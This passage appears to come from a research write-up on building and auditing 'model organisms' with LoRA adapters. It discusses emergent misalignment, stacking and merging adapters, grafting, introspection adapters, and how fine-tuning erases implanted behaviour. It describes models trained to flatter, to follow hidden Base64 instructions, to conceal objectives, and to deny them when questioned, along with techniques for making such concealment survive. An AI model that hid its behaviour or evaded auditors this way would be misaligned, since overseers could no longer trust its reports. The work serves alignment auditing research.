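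They then reduced the adapter to the minimum, a single rank-1 adapter on one matrix in layer 24 of the 48 layers of Qwen-14B, and raised the learning rate and scaling factor. The resulting organism gave misaligned answers 9.5% of the time after training on sports advice, 16% on medical advice and 21.5% on financial advice. More than 99.5% of its answers were coherent, though it should have been incoherent if training only a few directions had to cause spillover. Full-weight training of the same model reached up to 36% misaligned answers, with coherence above 98%. The small adapter seems to have weakened the misalignment without reducing coherence.

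GPT-4o measures coherence by reading the answers to eight open-ended questions and scoring each from 0 to 100, with a separate score for alignment. An answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so that garbled text isn't mistaken for misalignment. But 50 is a low bar, and the eight questions don't require long calculations or careful formatting. A coherence score of 99% shows that an organism can hold a short conversation, but it doesn't establish full fidelity to the base model.

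The judge also gives lower coherence scores to some readable answers. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, notes that models which learn the insecure code well tend to answer other questions in code too, and that the judge usually scores such answers as less coherent. Some of the original 33% may therefore have been working code given in response to non-coding questions. One commenter on *Open problems in emergent misalignment* saw a milder form of this after training Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on the insecure code at rank 32. The model stayed coherent but might suggest a coding challenge when a user complained of boredom. This is a failure of fidelity to the base model, and the training data is the likely cause.

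Cundy, of the research group FAR.AI, tested another way low rank could do harm. The hypothesis was that a constrained adapter cannot learn the narrow skill of writing insecure code, so it amplifies a malicious persona already in the model. Misalignment would then peak at an intermediate rank, because an adapter of very low rank would learn too little to matter and one of very high rank would learn the skill itself. Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds each. Loss on held-out insecure code fell steadily as rank rose, while average misalignment peaked at a rank of around 50.

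The peak fits the prediction but is weak evidence for it. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two questions, one about making a quick buck and one about being granted a wish. Misalignment was still present at the highest ranks, where the theory predicts it should disappear. Cundy also had to compress the model to 4-bit precision for ranks above 192, so those five settings differ from the others in precision as well as rank. The full-weight results from Turner and colleagues count against the strong form of the theory, since their models became broadly misaligned without a low-rank constraint. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* proposes that general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution to the training task than narrow misalignment, an explanation that doesn't depend on rank.

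Matched datasets better show how much the training content matters. Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained four frontier models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. They had each model play various characters while answering a questionnaire about morality. Training on insecure code reduced a measure of how consistently the models played a given character by 65% on average, and training on secure code reduced it by less. Some of the damage therefore came from fine-tuning on code at all, and the rest came from the code being insecure.

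Less obvious features of the data, such as length, can also mislead a builder. Rao and colleagues trained their model on risky financial advice, then on sound advice with much longer answers, then on risky advice again. With both the rank-1 and the rank-32 adapters, about 40 examples of sound advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. When the researchers matched the lengths of the sound and risky answers, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that longer test prompts also substantially shift the measured rate of misalignment.

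A builder who wants to compare two adapters should therefore train them on the same answers and test them with the same questions. Each adapter also needs more than one training run, because *Open problems in emergent misalignment* reports that models trained identically except for the random seed differ in how misaligned they become.

### Answers written by another model

AuditBench's transcripts trained Llama on answers that Claude wrote, and none of these emergent misalignment comparisons isolates the effect of doing so. Researchers call such answers off-model data. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of whatever text it is given, however unlikely the model was to write it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in *RL's Razor* that forgetting depends on how far the trained model's distribution of answers on the new task has moved from the base model's. Reinforcement learning, in which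 a model learns from its own attempts, favours solutions close to the base model, while supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far from it. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* likewise found substantial drift in models' internal representations and outputs after supervised training on answers the models had not written.

For the 2026 post *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, researchers used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train various models, the students, on other models' answers to Alpaca, a set of general chat requests. The students mostly kept their scores on following instructions and on multiple-choice knowledge questions, but some of them became much worse at mathematics that required long reasoning, even though the training had nothing to do with mathematics.

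The researchers considered four explanations. The first was that the student imitates a less capable teacher. That may contribute, but Qwen models also got worse after learning from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are more capable than the Qwen models. The second was that surprising text causes large changes to the weights. But how surprising the text was to the student only weakly predicted the damage, and lists of numbers written by the teacher did much less harm than its chat answers despite being more surprising.

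The third hypothesis was that the training adds something like random noise to the weights. To test it, the researchers trained students on a mixture in which the system prompt labeled each example as mode A or mode B, and only the mode B examples had the teacher's style. The students reasoned badly in mode B but normally in mode A, which general noise could not explain.

They favour the explanation that the student picks up the teacher's style of reasoning but isn't good at reasoning that way. Their strongest evidence is that a small amount of training on chat answers the student had written before it learned from the teacher usually restored most of its mathematical ability. So little training on unrelated chats could hardly have restored the ability if it had been erased.

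Full-weight training produced broadly the same pattern, so this kind of harm doesn't require a low-rank adapter. The adapter was safer in one case, a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Full-weight training made that model worse in both modes, and using its own answers did not fully restore it.

Mixing ordinary chats into the training data might help an organism keep its own manner if the base model wrote the replies, but Claude wrote the replies in AuditBench's chats. The post suggests this kind of mixing but doesn't test it on an organism.

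A builder can sometimes avoid using a different model as the teacher. The same researchers used prompt distillation to make models talk like pirates, with each model as its own teacher. This did little or no harm, except on the instruction-following test, which penalises some effects of the style. The flatterer could be built the same way, with Llama instructed to write the flattery. A builder would still need another teacher for behaviours that a chat model refuses to act out.

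### Settings to try first

None of these experiments varied rank, scale, learning rate and data together on one organism, so we can't say how much of the damage each one causes. The sizes of the effects still give a rough order of importance. Changing the learning rate alone can take a model from its best performance to zero. The share of incoherent answers fell from a third to about 1% alongside a change of data. The scaling factor matters mainly because it changes the size of the updates. Rank matters least, and lowering it often helps the model keep its other abilities. The main exception is a low-rank adapter trained at a high learning rate, where intruder dimensions can make LoRA worse than full-weight training.

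For a few thousand conversations and a finished chat model, reasonable starting points are:

- Rank 32 with an α of 64, and no rank-stabilised scaling. Biderman and colleagues recommend rank 256 for learning to program, but flattery needs much less capacity.
- Adapters on all layers. Both Biderman and colleagues and Thinking Machines found that models learned less when the adapters covered only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens.
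- Learning rates of 1 × 10⁻⁵, 2 × 10⁻⁵, 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 1 × 10⁻⁴, keeping the lowest one that makes the behaviour strong enough. Biderman and colleagues advise choosing the highest rate that trains stably, but they wanted as much new skill as possible. For full-weight training, divide these rates by ten.
- A new search for the learning rate after any change to α or the batch size.
- Ordinary chats answered by the base model itself, and demonstrations written by it where it will cooperate.
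- Three random seeds, plus a control adapter trained with the same settings on the ordinary chats alone. If the control is also incoherent, the implanted behaviour is not the cause.

A lower learning rate may not stop the behaviour from spreading. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one dataset, and none improved the model's alignment elsewhere without a higher training loss. If an organism writes clearly but misbehaves in too many contexts, the builder should first check whether the training data lacks examples of where the behaviour should stop. If it writes gibberish, the builder should lower the learning rate before changing the rank.

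## Adding further training stages: stacking and merging adapters

Builders of hidden-behaviour organisms often add concealment training as a second stage, and some organisms go through three stages. The builder can put the weight change from each added stage in the existing adapter, in a new adapter trained on top of it, or in a new adapter trained without it. These options can produce quite different models from the same data.

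### Four ways to add a stage

Let B₁A₁ be the flattery adapter and B₂A₂ the concealment adapter, and let s₁ and s₂ be their multipliers α/r.

The simplest option is to load B₁ and A₁ and keep training the same adapter on the concealment data. The rank stays at 64, and there is only one file. But this changes the weights that encode the flattery, so the builder can't recover the earlier stage without a saved copy.

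Stacking leaves those numbers alone. The builder freezes the flattery adapter and trains a new one beside it, so the organism's weights are

W = W₀ + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

and only B₂ and A₂ can change. Because B₂ starts at zero, concealment training begins from exactly the flattering model. The builder can later switch off the concealment and keep the flattery. Freezing doesn't guarantee that the flattery survives, however, since the new adapter can learn to cancel it.

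A builder can also merge the flattery adapter into the weights, store W₀ + s₁B₁A₁ as an ordinary model, and train a new adapter on that. This is the same as stacking in exact arithmetic, but in practice the merge rounds the weights, and the new adapter only works properly on the merged model. The adapters released as *sdf_can_detangle_em* were made this way. Their builder trained Qwen3.6-27B on documents meant to instil certain beliefs, merged the resulting adapter, and trained a second one on risky financial advice. The second stage had to start from a model that already held the beliefs because the experiment tested whether they change emergent misalignment.

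The last option is to train both adapters separately on the base model and then add both to it. The formula for W is the same as for stacking, but B₂ and A₂ have different values because the concealment adapter was trained on a model that doesn't flatter. The advantage is that a builder could in principle train one concealment adapter and add it to dozens of organisms.

| Method | What can change in stage two | Starting model for stage two |
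|---|---|---|
| Keep training the same adapter | B₁ and A₁ | The organism |
| Freeze and stack | B₂ and A₂ | The organism |
| Merge, then train a fresh adapter | B₂ and A₂ | The organism, with rounded weights |
| Train separately and sum | B₂ and A₂ | The base model, without the behaviour |

Preference training is another reason to use a new adapter. DPO and KTO compare the model in training with a fixed reference model, which here should be the organism as it was before concealment training. If the concealment has its own adapter, the software can recover the reference by switching that adapter off. If the builder keeps training the flattery adapter instead, switching it off gives plain Llama, and the loss measures every change against a model that was never trained to flatter. The *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's training library, lists ways around this. A builder can load two copies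 of the tuned model, which wastes memory, or merge the first adapter and create another on top.

### Summing adapters as products

An adapter acts on the model through the product BA, so a builder who wants to combine two adapters has to add their products. Suppose each matrix is a single number, with B₁ = 1, A₁ = 2, B₂ = 3, A₂ = 1 and both multipliers equal to one. Adding the products gives

B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ = 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5

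which is the change the layer gets when both adapters are active. Adding the matrices first gives

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = 4 × 3 = 12

The extra 7 comes from B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which pair half of one adapter with half of the other, though neither training run produced those pairs. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) derives the same cross terms for weighted averages of two adapters. The error also depends on how the second adapter's product is split between B₂ and A₂, which is arbitrary. If B₂ were 1 and A₂ were 3, the second adapter would work the same on its own, but adding the matrices first would give 2 × 5 = 10.

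The builder can get the exact sum as a single adapter by putting the columns of B₁ and B₂ side by side and stacking the rows of A₁ on those of A₂. Multiplying the two resulting matrices gives B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ with no cross terms. Two rank-64 adapters become one with 128 columns in B and 128 rows in A, so the sum has rank at most 128, or less if the adapters share directions.

The software may also recalculate the multiplier α/r from the new rank of 128, which would halve the strength of both adapters. *Open Vision Banana* (2026), an image-perception project, avoided this by multiplying each adapter's scale into its B matrix and setting the software's multiplier to one. On the three layers checked, the combined adapter differed from the weighted sum of the two original adapters by at most about 4 × 10⁻⁹.

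The option names in merging software can mislead a builder. Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods*, a 2024 post about its adapter library, describes an option called "cat" that joins the matrices as above, and one called "linear" that adds the A and B matrices separately. A third, "svd", adds the products and then compresses the result, by default to the larger of the two original ranks, which can discard part of a sum that needs rank 128. The post recommends starting with "cat", but the library's current manual uses "linear" in its example of combining a supervised adapter with a DPO adapter. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) advises against merging A and B separately because it can lead to poor performance.

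### Training the later stage on the organism

Even when two adapters are added correctly, the result is wrong if they have learned overlapping things. Suppose some output of the model starts at 0, the first stage moves it to 1, and the target in the second stage's training data is 1.2. An adapter trained on top of the first starts from 1 and learns the missing 0.2, so the two sum to 1.2. An adapter trained separately starts from 0 and learns the whole 1.2, so adding it to the first gives 2.2.

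Concealment training can easily create this kind of overlap. AuditBench's concealment data include demonstrations of the quirk, so an adapter trained on them from plain Llama would also learn some flattery. Adding it to the flattery adapter might make the model flatter too much. Averaging the two adapters would bring the toy output back to 1.1, but it would also halve anything only one of them had learned, such as the denial.

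Sheshadri and colleagues avoided the problem in AuditBench by training the concealment adapter on top of the frozen behaviour adapter, then summing the two. Because both adapters were active during the second stage, summing them reproduces the model trained in that stage, apart from rounding. The supervised version used the same learning rate as the first stage, and the KTO version used half that rate.

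In the auditing-game replication, Sheshadri and colleagues did the same with three stages. Each adapter had rank 256, so their sum can have rank up to 768. They trained on the documents at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, then ran each of the two DPO stages at 5 × 10⁻⁷. After the concealment stage, the model still exploited the reward-model biases, and its confession rate under automated questioning dropped to nearly zero, even when the questioner knew the secret or could write the start of the model's reply.

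Both projects show that freezing and summing adapters works, but neither compared it with the other three methods on the same data. The case for it over continuing to train one adapter therefore rests on the algebra and convenience.

Stacking also makes it easy to check that everything has loaded correctly. While B₂ is zero, the stacked model should behave exactly like the earlier one. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained new rank-16 adapters on top of frozen ones that made models less suggestible. Before the first training step, they required each stacked model to reproduce the earlier model's answers. A builder who sees a difference at that point has probably loaded the wrong base model, or lost or rescaled an adapter.

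### Separating the stages again

Once the builder has summed two adapters, an auditor with both the organism and its base model can subtract the base model's weights from the organism's to recover the combined weight change. Researchers have used this difference to try to remove the concealment from the AuditBench organisms. They took the singular value decomposition of each matrix of weight changes, kept only the component with the largest singular value, and added this rank-1 approximation to the base model.

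There was some reason to expect this to work. A matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … has a stable rank of

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

and in the adapter they examined most closely, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2. Although the sum of two rank-64 adapters could use 128 directions, the strongest one therefore held at least half of the squared size of a typical matrix. The researchers guessed that it held the quirk and that the weaker directions held the concealment.

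Each truncated model answered 15 questions about unusual traits, and GPT-5 used the answers to make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. For organisms trained on documents, one of the guesses was right 85% to 98% of the time. With the full adapter, the organism trained to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers reported little more than hedging. The truncated version answered that it might be too agreeable with people who claim certain professional affiliations.

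For organisms trained on transcripts, the success rate was only 18% to 38%. Truncation may still have removed the concealment. Most of those organisms did not reliably confess even before concealment training, so an auditor who questions them gains little by removing it. Their weight changes were also spread over more directions, which would make the training stages harder to separate.

The result doesn't establish that training puts each stage in its own direction, because a rank-1 change is smaller than the original, and a weaker adapter might lose its concealment first regardless of where the concealment is stored. Truncating to one direction also failed on the auditing-game replication, which has dozens of trained biases. The investigator found none of them at rank 1 and three each at ranks 2 and 3. At rank 3 it also suspected, for the first time, that reward models were involved.

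### Interference between separately trained adapters

Measurements of interference mostly come from adapters for ordinary skills. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, added four public adapters to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one each for mathematics, programming, general language tasks and medicine. Accuracy dropped from 70.7% to 60.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 62.8% to 44.5% on the programming test HumanEval, even though one of the adapters was for programming.

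Halving every weight change before adding it restored GSM8K to 70.5%, but HumanEval only to 56.1%. One possible reason halving helps, illustrated by the toy example, is that it offsets changes that several adapters share. But a single adapter lowered the score in three of the six combinations of adapter and test tried, so merging didn't cause all of the damage. The mathematics adapter's weight change was also about ten times as large as each of the others, so it made up most of the sum.

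A mismatched base model can make interference look much worse. In a controlled comparison, including an adapter trained on Llama 3 instead of Llama 3.1 raised the loss on GSM8K from 9.2 to 21.7 points. The file still loaded without trouble because the matrices have the same shapes. Aharon and colleagues checked a random sample of 80 public adapters, and only 7.5% passed their two tests, which require the declared base model to match exactly and the weight change to be large enough to matter. Anyone who publishes an organism as an adapter should give the exact version of its base model.

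Halving doesn't always make a merge work, and neither do more sophisticated merging rules. *Audit Before You Merge* found that TIES, a rule that drops small changes and resolves disagreements about their sign, kept the GSM8K score at the level of the unmerged model. But in *HiP-LoRA* (2026), standard adapters merged with TIES still lost an average of 13.8 points. Modified adapters, which limit changes along the model's strongest existing directions, lost 4.7. Independently trained adapters can evidently be made more compatible, but the builder has to plan for this before training.

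*Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (Zou, 2026) studies a case closer to concealment. One adapter had learned medical text and another had learned to follow instructions, including instructions not to show reasoning. Zou gave the medical adapter a weight of α and the instruction adapter a weight of 1 − α, and found that written reasoning returned as α rose. Zou calculated the headline 3- to 15-fold increase at α = 1, where the instruction adapter has a weight of zero, so it compares two single adapters and does not measure the effect of merging. Even the intermediate mixtures weaken the suppressing adapter as they strengthen the medical one. The paper offers a theory of conflicting subspaces, but the practical lesson for organisms is simply that a builder who gives a concealment adapter a weight below one should expect less concealment.

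### Grafting: training on an earlier checkpoint

Sometimes a builder has good reason to train an adapter on a different model from the one that will use it. To install documents before chat training without repeating the chat training each time, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, propose a shortcut called grafting. They train the document adapter on the raw pretrained model and then add its weight change, Δ, to the finished chat model. The algebra is

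W_chat + Δ = W_raw + Δ + (W_chat − W_raw)

The right-hand side starts with the raw model, adds the change from document training, and then adds the change from the developer's own chat training. Grafting therefore sums the changes from two separately trained stages, one of which is the whole of chat training. It matches the real pipeline only if chat training would have changed the weights in about the same way after document training as it did without it.

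The researchers rebuilt four AuditBench behaviours this way, including self-promotion and hard-coding the answers to programming tests, and compared each graft with an organism trained directly on the chat model. A grading model scored the behaviour from 0 to 100. They also measured how much higher a probability the model assigned to the existence of real things than to that of invented ones, whose names never appeared in the documents. Finally, they measured how decisively the model chose between pairs of options, where 0 means it chose at random.

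| Model, before concealment training | Behaviour | Gap between real and invented | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 24.5 | 87.4 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained directly | 60.9 | 31.4 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, grafted | 53.6 | 69.7 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, untrained | 27.2 | 78.0 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained directly | 74.6 | 22.6 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, grafted | 42.5 | 66.1 | 73.3 |

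The directly trained Qwen models gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, compared with 25% for the grafts and 1% for the untrained model. Training the models to treat a fictional AI company as real seems to have damaged them by making them more likely to treat other fiction as real.

Grafts may do less damage only because they install less. On Llama, the graft raised the behaviour score by only about 15 points, against 47 for direct training. An experiment with false facts on Qwen3-14B provides partial evidence against this explanation. Nutter and colleagues stopped direct training as soon as it had instilled belief in the facts about as strongly as the graft had. The graft still scored higher on a mixture of capability tests (78.1 against 66.3) and on decisiveness (60.1 against 33.1). They did not run the same matched comparison for the Llama organisms, where the difference in strength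 was largest.

Concealment training on top of the graft nearly eliminated that difference, leaving the Llama grafts about 2 points behind. The researchers suggest the demonstrations in the concealment data helped. After this training, however, the grafted Qwen organisms had lost slightly more capability than the directly trained ones (10.8 points against 9.1), mostly because they followed instructions less well. A graft's advantage may therefore shrink as the builder adds stages.

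The choice of early checkpoint also matters. OLMo-3, a family of open models, has public checkpoints from every stage of training, so the researchers could train the same animal-welfare adapter at several points and add each version to the final 32-billion-parameter chat model. The adapter trained before any chat training caused no loss of decisiveness, while those trained later reduced it by 17 to 29 points. However, the early adapter produced a weaker behaviour, scoring 42.4 against 57.0 for direct training. *Graft organisms*, a public collection of such adapters, includes some for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3. One trained at the end of the first pretraining stage installed essentially none of the intended behaviour in the chat model, while one trained partway through chat training worked as well as direct training. A checkpoint from the very end of pretraining looks like the best compromise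 so far, though each adapter in the collection comes from a single training run.

Grafting works less well with conversations than with documents. Nutter and colleagues trained raw Qwen3-14B on the bad medical and financial advice that produces emergent misalignment. Grafted onto the chat model at normal strength, the adapters produced almost no misaligned answers (0.13% for medicine and zero for finance), whereas direct training produced 15% and 17%. Multiplying the medical adapter by 3 raised the rate to 15.8%, and multiplying the financial one by 2.5 raised it to 12.2%. The answers remained mostly coherent. Separately trained stages can overshoot, as in the toy example, but an adapter can also have too little effect on a model it wasn't trained on, and the builder then has to search for a strength that works.

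The researchers also compared a graft with the pipeline it imitates. They trained raw Qwen3-14B on the animal-welfare documents and then on 200,000 samples of chat, science and programming. This model scored 46 for the behaviour, and the graft scored 72. On GSM8K, the model scored 92% and the graft 65%, while a chat model trained directly on the documents scored only 3%. The graft is clearly a better shortcut here than direct training, but it showed the behaviour more strongly and was worse at maths than the model it stands in for. A company's chat training would use far more than 200,000 samples, and nobody has yet made the comparison at that scale. The paper also leaves open whether a builder can combine several document adapters this way.

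### Introspection adapters

A separately trained adapter can also work on organisms it has never met if its training covered enough of them. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a single adapter to make organisms describe their own hidden behaviour. They first built several hundred organisms from one base model, usually Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with its own behaviour adapter Δᵢ. At every step they picked some of these organisms, kept their Δᵢ frozen, and trained one shared adapter A to minimise

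−log P(y | x), with the model set to M + Δᵢ + A

where M is the base model, x is a question about unusual behaviour and y is a correct description of what organism i does. No single description fits all of the organisms, so A has to draw on whatever each Δᵢ changed. A DPO stage then trained the adapter to prefer accurate reports to invented ones.

The researchers added the finished adapter to the AuditBench organisms, none of which it had trained on. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 organisms. An auditing agent using it identified the behaviour in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% for the next best tool in their comparison. The lead may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for a tool that has the organism continue many openings written by another model.

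On the auditing-game replication, the organism's responses revealed 16 of the 52 biases with the adapter and 2 without it. The responses with the adapter never stated the objective behind the biases. When the adapter was applied to AuditBench organisms that don't hide any abilities, 15.8% of responses falsely reported hidden abilities. An auditor therefore has to treat these responses as leads to check.

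The result means that concealment trained into one adapter gives builders little protection against someone who can add another. Shenoy and colleagues needed the base model and a large set of practice organisms, but they did not need to know anything about the concealment data.

### Rounding when merging in bfloat16

Most large models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. The next number it can represent above 1.0 is 1.0078. If an adapter adds 0.003 to a weight of 1.0, the result rounds back to 1.0 and the merged weight doesn't change. If it adds 0.005, the result rounds up to 1.0078, a larger change than the adapter's 0.005. The gaps between representable numbers are smaller for smaller weights, so a change generally disappears if it is less than about 0.2% to 0.4% of the weight it modifies.

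While the adapter stays separate, its small numbers keep their own precision and contribute to the layer's output. The loss happens at the merge, and it depends on whether the builder merges the adapters one at a time or sums them first. Suppose two stages each add 0.003 to a weight of 1.0. Merging them one at a time leaves the weight at 1.0 both times, because each change is rounded away. Summing the adapters first gives a change of 0.006, which rounds the weight up to 1.0078. A builder who has to merge should therefore sum all the adapters at higher precision and round once.

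Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured how much of a deliberately small update was lost when it was merged into a Nemotron model with 120 billion weights. The median change was 1.5% of a rounding step, and only 2.6% of the adapted weights received a change of at least half a step, the amount needed to move them. The merge kept 34% of the update's size. The remaining update had a cosine similarity of only about 0.26 to the one training had produced, so scaling it up would not have restored the original. In a release that stores some weights in 8 bits and others in 4, the merge kept only 7%.

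Few organisms will be affected that much, because builders usually want a strong behaviour and train for longer. Sandha and colleagues found that the surviving share grew from 7% after 5 training steps to 34% after 100. A concealment stage with a very low learning rate is more at risk than the behaviour stage before it. In the worst case, a merge could leave the flattery intact and remove part of the denial. Sandha and colleagues addressed the problem by rounding the weights at every training step, so that the training loss already reflects the effect of the merge.

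Gupta and colleagues show how to check a merge. Before looking at any results, they decided to accept a merged model only if at least 99% of its answers to 3,406 prompts matched those of the unmerged one and none of three main scores moved by more than 2 percentage points. Only 3 of their 51 models passed. Agreement ranged from 92.4% to 99.1%, and most scores moved very little, except with a reinforcement-learning method that made small, widely spread weight changes. After the merge, the Gemma models trained with this method followed misleading hints of new kinds 5.9 percentage points more often, so the merge had undone part of their training. Gupta and colleagues went back to unmerged adapters for nearly all of their results.

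The builder of an organism can run the same comparison with random sampling turned off, and should repeat the strength and confession tests on the merged model. If the merged model fails, the builder can release the adapters unmerged, which makes the model somewhat slower to run.

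## How later fine-tuning erases the implanted behaviour

A new training stage can remove behaviour that an earlier stage installed, however the new stage is added. This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on a second task loses what it learned from the first. It can happen even when the new data doesn't oppose the old behaviour, because the training loss covers only the new examples and doesn't reward the model for keeping that behaviour.

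A single training step shows how this happens. Let L_old be the loss on examples of the implanted behaviour, which is low when the behaviour is strong, and L_new the loss on the new data. Plain gradient descent changes the weights by −η∇L_new, where η is the learning rate and ∇L_new is the direction in which the new loss rises fastest. For a small step, the old loss then changes by about

ΔL_old ≈ −η (∇L_old · ∇L_new)

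If the two gradients point in similar directions, the step also strengthens the old behaviour. If they are at right angles, the step doesn't affect it. If they point in opposing directions, the old behaviour weakens, and later steps won't restore it because they don't minimise L_old. Keeping some of the old examples in the data, as AuditBench did for concealment training, puts L_old back into the objective.

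### Honesty training on the side-constraint organism

Forgetting is most awkward when the later training is itself the auditing method under test, as happened with an organism that obeys hidden instructions. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B to follow a "secret side constraint", an extra instruction written in Base64, a standard way to encode text as letters and digits. For example, when a user asks about quantum computing and the prompt includes a coded instruction to frame the answer as people talking, the organism writes a dialogue between Alice and Bob. If the user then asks about hidden instructions, it won't reveal them.

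Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, proposed self-report fine-tuning to make such models more honest. The training data consists of short conversations about factual questions. In half of them the assistant gives a wrong answer and admits it when asked, and in the other half it gives a right answer and stands by it. They hoped that a model that learned to admit factual errors would also admit to hidden objectives.

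In 2026, a team that included two of the method's inventors rebuilt the side-constraint organism and tested the method on it. Of 400 new prompts, 176 contained a coded instruction. Before honesty training, the organism obeyed 143 of these instructions (81%) and confessed once. After training on 770 conversations, it confessed on 103 of the 176 prompts (59%).

After fine-tuning on the honesty data, the organism's confessions rose from 1 to 103, even though the data never mentioned side constraints. An auditor who measured only confessions would call this a success and miss that the organism now obeyed only 14 of the 176 coded instructions (7.95%). At least 89 of the confessions were therefore false. The organism also confessed after 27.68% of the 224 prompts that contained no coded instruction.

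The wording of the confessions shows that they came from the honesty data, in which an assistant gives a wrong answer and then admits it. One prompt asked the organism to expand the sentence "It changed my life", with a coded instruction to answer in Russian. The organism replied "That was a lie." When asked whether it was working under a side objective, it replied that its last answer was not the truth.

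Comparing prompts with and without a coded instruction doesn't solve the problem. The organism confessed about twice as often when an instruction was present, but the increase is more likely to come from the strange string in the prompt than from the organism's knowledge of its own behaviour. Such a string would make "yes" a more plausible answer to a question about hidden instructions, whether or not the model followed them.

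The remedy is to count a confession only if the behaviour occurred in the same conversation:

conditional confession rate = conversations with both the behaviour and a confession / conversations with the behaviour

If the denominator falls from 143 conversations to 14, the training has removed most of what the auditor wanted to study, and the remaining conversations are too few for a precise estimate. Seven confessions in 14 conversations would give a 95% confidence interval for the confession rate of about 23% to 77%. The remaining conversations may also be unusual, for instance because their instructions were the easiest to follow.

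Even the conditional confession rate can mislead when a model confesses whether or not it has obeyed. The team also tried a second kind of honesty training, which Wang and colleagues had devised in 2025. After training on up to 4,000 examples, the organism obeyed 12.5% of the instructions and confessed in 89.8% of the conversations. It did both in about 11.9%, so it confessed in around 95% of the conversations in which it had obeyed. But it also confessed in about 89% of those in which it had not. An auditor therefore needs both rates, and a method works only to the extent that it raises the first above the second. Wang and colleagues had tested their method on side-constraint organisms without reporting whether the organisms still obeyed, so their results don't show how many of the confessions were true.

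Methods that don't change the weights can't cause forgetting, though they may fail in other ways. Pushing the model's internal activations in a "truthful" direction produced no genuine confessions, and it produced false ones on up to 12% of 400 prompts without an instruction.

### Ordinary chat data and other organisms

Fine-tuning on general chat data also removed most of the implanted behaviour, so the effect was not specific to honesty training. The team fine-tuned the original organism on Alpaca, the chat data used in the experiments on answers written by other models. Obedience fell from 81.8% to about 8% after 500 examples and did not meaningfully recover as training continued to 4,000. Neither raising the adapter's rank nor merging the first adapter into the weights prevented this kind of loss.

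The organism's original training mixed 43,000 side-constraint examples and 5,000 denials with 430,000 ordinary Alpaca chats, and the organism still learned to obey the side constraints. Later fine-tuning on a tiny number of Alpaca chats alone undid most of that learning, as the gradient argument predicts. Including ordinary chats in the original training is therefore not enough to make a behaviour durable.

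The organism may have kept its hidden objective and lost only its ability to read Base64. To test this, the team used another of Cywiński's organisms, Taboo, which is trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it and doesn't need to decode anything. After fine-tuning on 4,000 Alpaca examples, a version whose word was "smile" said it in response to 175 of 200 prompts designed to draw it out (87.5%), so losing the ability to read Base64 is not a sufficient explanation. However, Taboo's original training used only 300 conversations of hints and 150 refusals to reveal the word, and behaviour implanted with more thorough training might have held up better.

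A commenter asked whether training on invented documents would implant a behaviour more deeply. One of the researchers tested an organism that had learned to flatter from such documents, as in AuditBench. It flattered in 22 of 25 replies (88%) before self-report fine-tuning and in none afterwards, when it also made four confessions, all false. Alpaca training gave very similar results. When asked when the Berlin Wall fell, the organism had originally praised the user's intellectual curiosity at length. After retraining, it gave no praise and answered "1985" (the wall fell in 1989).

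With 25 questions, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%, but the drop is still clear. The flatterer is supposed to flatter in every conversation, so each plain Alpaca answer contradicts that behaviour. The Alpaca data did not directly contradict the side constraint, because coded instructions never come up in ordinary chats. Always-on behaviours are therefore probably especially vulnerable to untargeted training, meaning further fine-tuning on data unrelated to the implanted behaviour, and forgetting may be only part of the reason.

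One of the side-constraint organism's original builders suggested that all of these organisms had learned something new and very specific that was of no use in the second stage, and that a change to existing knowledge might last longer. The team tested this on a Qwen model with an implanted belief that Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic gold medal in 2024. Over 48 questions, Alpaca training reduced the belief from 77% to 29%. In a second version, trained on a negated form of the claim, the belief fell from 75% to 31%.

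The edited belief therefore kept about 38% of its original strength, while the side constraint kept about 10%. This fits the suggestion, but the two organisms also had different base models and training, so the comparison can't show that editing existing knowledge helped. Even the edited belief lost more than half its strength after fine-tuning on ordinary chat data, so it was not very durable.

The same researcher also suspected that some of the damage may come from learning to imitate the style of the Alpaca answers, which another model wrote. The drop might be smaller if the organism's base model answered the same prompts instead. The team did not run this test, which would take little effort and would separate the effect of unfamiliar answers from the effect of leaving out the old examples. Using the base model's answers might make little difference for a model trained to flatter, because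 those answers would also contradict the flattery.

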